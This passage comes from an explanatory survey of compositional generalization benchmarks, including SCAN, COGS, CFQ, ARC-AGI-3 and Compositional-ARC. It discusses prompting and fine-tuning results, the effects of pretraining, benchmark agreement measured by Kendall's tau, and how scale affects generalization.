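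Scores then rose within months. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. GPT-6 Astra scored as high as 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 scored 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

Smaller laboratories have succeeded too. Tufa Labs won a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.6%. All the winning programs are open source and can run offline (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). But many smaller models still do very badly on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored less than 3%, compared with 89% on ARC-AGI-1 and 61% on ARC-AGI-2, both of which show the model worked examples of each puzzle.

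#### How the best systems did it

GPT-6 Astra kept notes in a shorthand it invented, recording where objects were, what the controls did and which moves to make next. One of its plans was "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for moving parts of the puzzle. The model turned an unstated goal into a list of actions as explicit as a SCAN command, then carried it out.

Astra also needed fewer actions on 96% of the levels than the median for people who completed them. ARC Prize had calculated the median for each level after testing about 500 members of the public. Trying moves at random in the game would have taken far more actions, but this measure doesn't count the possibilities a model considers before it acts.

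Memory had a surprisingly large effect. In ARC Prize's standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the other setup, the system also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long histories. Here are Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | With retained reasoning |
|---|---|---|
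| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model is the same throughout, so the gap between the columns can't be due to an inability to infer goals or combine actions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had passed the first level in the standard setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

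The best systems can therefore find actions for themselves, even when they have to discover the goal first. This is a much stronger result than anything TranSGrid's small networks achieved, but it answers a different question. Qi and colleagues controlled all of their networks' training data, so they could say which test problems were unlike the training problems. Nobody can do this for GPT-6 Astra, because although the games were new, its training may have included many of the mechanics and plans they require. The model could also observe the result of every move, unlike the TranSGrid networks.

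### Search or composition?

Outcome goals have a serious drawback as tests of composition, because two different kinds of failure get the same score. Someone who fails to find the four rotations that make TranSGrid's double swap may not know how overlapping rotations combine, or may know but never have tried the right four.

High scores are ambiguous too. Given enough time and memory, the program that searches forward from the start and backward from the target would solve every TranSGrid problem of up to nine moves without learning anything from examples or using any patterns of moves. SCAN avoids this problem because it gives the learner nothing to search for. If a network translates "jump" correctly but not "jump twice", poor search can't be the reason.

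Qi and colleagues count finding the actions as part of systematic generalization. That is a good reason to use outcome goals, but it doesn't justify blaming every failure on poor composition. They try to separate finding the actions from composition by giving the network all but the last action, but this also leaves it with fewer decisions to make.

A better design would present the same combination of actions in several versions. For the double swap, they could be:

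| Version | What the solver receives | What the solver must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | The starting board and the four rotations | The final board |
| Choice | Both boards and several possible series | The series that works |
| Small search | Both boards and the four rotations of the two blocks | A working series, out of 256 of length four |
| Full search | Both boards and all 86 moves | A working series, out of about 55 million of length four |

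The rotations interact in the same way in every row. From the small search to the full one, only the number of available moves changes, which makes the number of possible series about 214,000 times larger. A network that passes the first three versions and fails the last has trouble with search. A network that fails even at execution can't work out the combined effect of the rotations, however well it searches. In the choice version, the wrong series should be near misses, such as the same rotations in another order, so that the solver can't easily rule them out.

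For this to test generalization, training would have to include all four versions but leave out the same combinations from each. Otherwise a network might learn the double swap in the execution version and recall it in the search version.

A fifth version could show the solver the new board after every move. If that alone raised the solve rate, the network's problem would be keeping track of the board. Researchers should also count how many series of moves a solver tries before it succeeds. A program that searches blindly needs about as many attempts for practiced combinations as for new ones of the same length. A solver that has learned reusable patterns should need far fewer for the practiced ones, and researchers could then measure generalization separately from search by how much of that advantage carries over to new combinations.

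The same approach would work for ARC-AGI-3. Some players could receive the goal in words, others the rules, and others both. Sikarwar and colleagues similarly gave their network the target's location, and this change alone showed that its errors on gSCAN and ReaSCAN had different causes.

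## What the scores of large language models show

Nearly all the networks described so far learned one artificial task from scratch, and most were tiny. A large language model has already learned from a vast amount of text before it receives its first SCAN command. Researchers can then train it further on the commands (fine-tuning) or put a few worked examples in its input (prompting). The choice between these methods can affect its score more than the size of the model does.

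### Least-to-most prompting

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, solved nearly all of SCAN without training a model on it. Their method breaks a problem into easier ones and has the model solve them in order, adding each answer to the input for the next. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) illustrates it with "look around right thrice and walk twice":

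1. The model receives eight examples of how to break up a command. It splits the new one into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice".
2. In a new prompt, it receives 14 worked translations followed by "look right", and answers RTURN LOOK.
3. That answer joins the prompt, followed by "look around right". The model only has to repeat the earlier result four times.
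4. "Look around right thrice" repeats the new result three times, and "walk twice" adds WALK WALK, which makes 26 actions in all.

Zhou and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods on SCAN's length split. Standard prompting gives only the 14 commands and their translations. Chain-of-thought prompting also gives the reasoning behind each translation, but doesn't break up the new command. The models are early ones from OpenAI, and the table gives accuracy in percent:

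| Method | code-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.4 | 6.0 | 16.7 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.2 |
| Least-to-most | 60.7 | 76.0 | 99.7 |

The best model made only 13 errors. In seven it treated "after" as "and", and in six it misapplied "twice" or "thrice" to a phrase with "around", for instance by producing nine repetitions instead of twelve.

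The same model scored 16% or 99.7% depending on the procedure, so its low scores can't mean that it was unable to apply SCAN's rules. But the procedure behind the higher score also made the task easier. Zhou and colleagues chose the 14 translations to cover the meaning of every SCAN command. One of their eight decomposition examples shows how to break down "look around right thrice", without translating it. The length split keeps this kind of phrase out of training. The model could also write "LOOK" * 3 and leave the expansion to a script, so it didn't have to keep count through 48 actions.

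Their other test, joining the last letters of a list of words ("think, machine" gives "ke"), isolates the effect of length better. The prompts showed lists of two and three words, and the test lists had four to 12. With least-to-most prompting, accuracy fell from 94% at four words to 74% at 12. With chain-of-thought prompting, it fell from 84% to 32%. If every word carried the same independent risk of error, the scores at 12 words would be about 83% and 60%. Accumulated errors therefore explain about half of the decline with least-to-most prompting and less than half of the decline with chain-of-thought prompting.

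The method needed changes to work on COGS and CFQ. *Towards Compositionally Generalizable Semantic Parsing in Large Language Models* (Mannekote, 2024) lists three obstacles: natural sentences are harder to break up, the meaning of one part may depend on the rest, and the necessary background may not fit into the prompt. The second obstacle hardly arises in SCAN, so the near-perfect score depended partly on SCAN's linear composition.

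### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) compares two ways of training pretrained models on these benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to predict each symbol of the reference answer. Reinforcement learning starts after a first round of supervised training. The model writes eight complete answers to each input, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more probable. The simplest reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else.

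They used versions of Llama and Qwen from 2024, with 8 billion and 7 billion weights. GeoQuery, one of their benchmarks, pairs questions about geography with database queries. The table gives exact-match accuracy in percent, with the simple reward in the reinforcement learning columns:

| Test | Llama, supervised | Llama, reinforcement | Qwen, supervised | Qwen, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
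| SCAN, length split | 11.9 | 18.5 | 18.4 | 22.7 |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0 | 71.5 | 78.1 | 79.1 |
| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 | 82.1 | 83.2 |
| GeoQuery, new templates | 50.4 | 52.5 | 73.7 | 75.3 |
| GeoQuery, length split | 43.2 | 45.9 | 28.2 | 32.1 |
| CFQ, average of three MCD splits | 81.1 | 83.1 | 78.7 | 80.5 |

The networks of 2019 had scored only 15–19% on CFQ, so the verdict on them doesn't apply to pretrained models. On SCAN's length split, though, the best of Lake and Baroni's networks had already reached 20.8% in 2018. A second reward, which gave partial credit for the right actions and the right pattern of repetition, raised Llama's score to 23.4%.

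These scores are close to 19.8%, the share of test commands that don't contain the missing combination of "around" and "thrice". That combination may not be why the models failed, because accuracy also fell as the outputs grew longer. But a model that could handle both the combination and the length would have scored far higher. Even when Fu and Liu drew ten answers per command and counted a success if any was right, no version of Llama scored above 24.4%.

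Reinforcement learning mostly made Llama more likely to give correct answers that it could already produce occasionally. With one answer per command, the simple reward raised accuracy from 11.0% to 18.6%, but with ten answers, the supervised and reinforced versions both reached 23.8%. On CFQ and GeoQuery, the supervised models' errors also contained more of the three-symbol fragments that were common in training, much as Lake and Baroni's "mix and match" account would predict.

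The COGS scores also need to be broken down by kind of test. Eighteen of the benchmark's 21 kinds are lexical, so a model that solved all of those and no others would score 86%. T5, an early pretrained model, scored 97% on the lexical tests but 0%, 0% and 9% on the three structural ones. A model can therefore score just above 80% overall while failing almost completely on new structures. In 2025, Jabbar and colleagues still wrote that no current model made progress on the test with prepositional phrases in subjects.

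These results don't show the limits of the leading models of 2026, which are far more capable than the two that Fu and Liu tested. Published SCAN scores for the leading models are hard to find. A high score would need careful interpretation, because a model that can write and run code could translate every command with a short program.

### A puzzle with three changes at once

*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests compositional generalization with pictures instead of language. Each puzzle shows an object on a 10-by-10 grid. The object's shape, its color and the presence of a certain neighbor can each trigger a change. In one puzzle, the shape makes the object rotate clockwise, the color makes it move one cell to the right, and the neighbor makes it grow leftward. The solver receives 12 study examples, six with one trigger and six with two, and must draw the result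 for an object with all three.

Mondorf and colleagues trained a Transformer with only 5.7 million weights by Lake and Baroni's meta-learning method, using about 83,000 puzzles with constantly changing rules. The test required sets of three changes that had never occurred together in training. In an easier version, three study examples showed the same three-way combination as the test. The table gives exact-match accuracy in percent:

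| Model | Combination shown | Combination new |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.1 | 2.7 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 64.0 | 0.5 |
| 8-billion-weight model specialized in grid puzzles | 95.7 | 0.7 |
| The same, after training on the study examples | – | 78.2 |
| Small meta-trained Transformer | 99.9 | 78.3 |

The three general models are long out of date, and by November 2026 newer models from the same two companies scored over 99% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. GPT-4o and Gemini did badly even in the easier version, so they had some trouble with the grids themselves. The fall in o3-mini's score is more informative. In over 30% of its errors, the model applied only one of the three changes.

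A little training on the study examples, none of which had three triggers, raised the specialized model's score from 0.7% to 78.2%. The model could evidently combine three triggers after training on the puzzle's conventions, which supports the view that many failures come from the training data.

The small network's success depended heavily on its study examples. It averaged 86.7% over four divisions of the data. The average fell to 75.3% when the study examples left out single changes and to only 21.0% when they left out two-way combinations, though this last result varied widely between divisions. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that combining three single changes directly is harder than adding one to a familiar pair.

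Missing information may also have contributed, because the order of the changes can matter. Take a bar one cell high and two cells wide. If it grows upward by a row and then rotates, it becomes a square of four cells. If it rotates first and then grows, it becomes a column of three. Only an example with both triggers can show which order applies. A network could still learn the order during training if it were the same in every puzzle.

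Willkomm and colleagues classify high accuracy on new puzzles of a kind the model has practiced as benchmark evidence, the weakest of their three levels. They trained their copy of Lake and Baroni's network with 15 study examples per problem, and its accuracy fell from 88% to 41% when they increased the number of examples per problem at test time from 25 to 40.

### What pretraining may already have taught

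The add-jump split makes "jump" a new word only for a network trained only on SCAN. A language model's pretraining text almost certainly contains phrases like "jump twice". The test therefore no longer measures what a learner can do with a word that appeared only in isolation during training, although one can argue that pretraining merely supplies the evidence a fair test requires.

Researchers measured the effect in 2022 by fine-tuning T5 on altered versions of COGS. They replaced test words such as "hedgehog" with either strings like "bahufowu", which don't occur in T5's pretraining text, or new symbols added to its vocabulary. Overall accuracy fell from 83% to 64–69% with the strings and to 32% or less with the symbols. The researchers concluded that earlier work had substantially overestimated how well pretrained models generalize.

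They also tested the same words in new sentences but familiar positions, which helps to explain the fall. These are the results for lexical generalization alone:

| Test words | New position | Familiar position |
|---|---|---|
| Real words | 96% | 97% |
| Made-up strings | 74–80% | 70–78% |
| New symbols, encoded at random | 37% | 79% |
| New symbols, encoded as the average of known words | 7% | 38% |

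With made-up strings, T5 did no worse in new positions than in familiar ones, so its difficulty was with the strange words themselves. With new symbols, the new position made a large difference. A smaller T5 without any pretraining scored 87% on the lexical tests with new symbols, compared with 33% for the fully pretrained version, so pretraining had made T5 worse at using words encoded in this way.

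Exposure matters more in some tasks than in others. *Exploring Continual Learning of Compositional Generalization in NLI* (2024) describes a similar check for a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Replacing the important words with invented ones, such as "manage" with "blicke", did not affect the results.

Knowledge of particular English words also cannot explain all the benefits of pretraining. In *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, Orhan (2021) found that pretraining only on other languages or even on computer code improved scores on SCAN and COGS, while pretraining on protein sequences mostly lowered them. In *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020) suggest that pretraining mainly gives similar words similar encodings, so that the model can substitute one for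 another. In their experiments, pretraining nearly solved add-jump, where substitution is enough, but lowered accuracy on the length split by 8.5 points on average.

A model's training data may also include the benchmark itself, because SCAN's commands and answers have been public since 2018. Code-davinci-002 scored 16.7% under standard prompting, which suggests that it couldn't simply recall the answers. Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data of newer models, so testing with a made-up vocabulary is safer than relying on a public test set.

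### Whether the benchmarks agree

If several tests measure the same ability, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, checked this with six kinds of model, some pretrained and some not, on 18 splits of four datasets. They compared rankings by Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

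A value of 1 means that two splits rank the models identically, and 0 means that they agree on the order of as many pairs of models as they disagree on. The average between splits was 0.22. Six models form 15 pairs, so this roughly corresponds to agreeing on nine pairs and disagreeing on six. Only ten of the 153 pairs of splits reached 0.7, Sun and colleagues' threshold for strong agreement. Repeated runs on the same split averaged just 0.76.

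A single test of compositional generalization can be misleading. The pretrained models T5 and BART scored similarly on COGS (83% and 79%), but on SCAN's add-jump split T5 scored 95.0% and BART scored 0.4%.

Splits of the two human-written datasets agreed much more (0.54 on average) than splits of the two artificial datasets (0.22). Agreement between human-written and artificial data was 0.19. Two splits of the same dataset also tended to agree more than two splits that had the same purpose, such as testing length, but came from different datasets. A score therefore partly reflects how well a model suits the vocabulary and format of the data.

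The low average somewhat exaggerates the disagreement. On add-jump, five of the six models scored below 1%, so their order is mostly due to chance, but Kendall's τ gives the difference between any two of them as much weight as the gap between T5 and BART.

### From SCAN to translation

Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021), in *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, asked whether a change that helps on SCAN also helps with real languages. They gave a Transformer a gate that controls how much each attention layer contributes, and had the model learn how much weight to give words at different distances. These changes raised its accuracy on SCAN's add-jump test from 3.4% to 43.0%.

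The modified Transformer chosen for translation matched the ordinary one on a standard German–English dataset. It improved the translation score by 3.6–13.1% between English and Nepali or Sinhala, where training data are scarce.

They also built a French counterpart of add-jump. Most French adjectives follow the noun, as in "réponse spécifique" ("specific response"), but some come before it, as in "nouvelle réponse" ("new response"). In training, "response" appeared only with the adjective "specific", while "new" appeared with many other nouns. The test included sentences with "new response". On 659 such sentences, with eight nouns, the modified Transformer did 14% better.

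So the ability that SCAN measures does matter in real language, chiefly where the training data lack the necessary combinations. When data are plentiful, a model without this ability can still do well because most combinations appear in its training data. Gains on SCAN don't necessarily transfer to other artificial tasks either. Furrer and colleagues tested a network designed for SCAN, which encodes the meaning of words separately from the structure of the command, and found no significant gain on CFQ.

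### The effect of scale

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, make the strongest case that size and data can be enough. They trained simple networks, without attention or any built-in machinery for composition, on tasks assembled from modules. Each module is a table of weights Θ, and a task mixes several of them in proportions z:

output = Ω · ReLU(Σ zₖ Θₖ x)

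Here x is the input, Ω turns the result into an output, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. ReLU makes the modules interact. If one module contributes 2 at some point and another contributes −3, ReLU gives 2 for the first alone and 0 for the second alone. Together they sum to −1, so ReLU gives 0, whereas adding their separate results would give 2.

The number of possible combinations grows quickly, from 560 ways to choose three modules out of 16 to 906,192 ways to choose six out of 32. Redhardt and colleagues trained networks on some of the combinations and tested them on the rest. Accuracy rose with the number of training tasks and the size of the network, and the number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible combinations. The networks succeeded whether the input named the modules, described them in words or only gave examples of the task, although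 some forms of input required a larger network.

They also proved that a network can approximate any such family of tasks with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, whereas memorizing every combination would take exponentially more. The proof shows that a compact solution exists, but not that training will find it.

Success also depended on which combinations the training included. Every module had to appear, and no group of modules could appear only with each other. By analogy, SCAN's add-jump split breaks the second condition, because "jump" never occurs with any other word in training. The around-right split meets it, because "around left" and "walk right" connect both words to the rest of the language. Larger networks of this kind should therefore be more likely to succeed on around-right than on add-jump, though SCAN's rules differ too much from these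 tasks for the theory to guarantee it.

More data of the same kind may not help. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* reports that image models lost 27–95% of their accuracy on unseen combinations in basic settings, and that adding examples of combinations already in the training data wasn't enough. Generalization improved when each concept took more distinct values, even if the dataset stayed the same size.

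Larger models have had mixed results on the benchmarks. In 2022, Linlu Qiu, Peter Shaw and colleagues found that fine-tuned models hardly improved with size and sometimes got worse, according to Mannekote's survey. Models that only received examples in their input improved with size, but large ones still scored below much smaller fine-tuned models. Widening the layers of Willkomm and colleagues' meta-trained Transformer from 32 to 128 units raised its accuracy from 22.1% to 93.4%, but doubling the width again added only 2.1 points.

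Redhardt and colleagues built their own tasks, so they could control which combinations their networks were trained on. Nobody has a complete list of the modules for ordinary text, so when a language model fails on a new combination, researchers usually can't tell whether its training lacked the necessary coverage or the model failed to use it.
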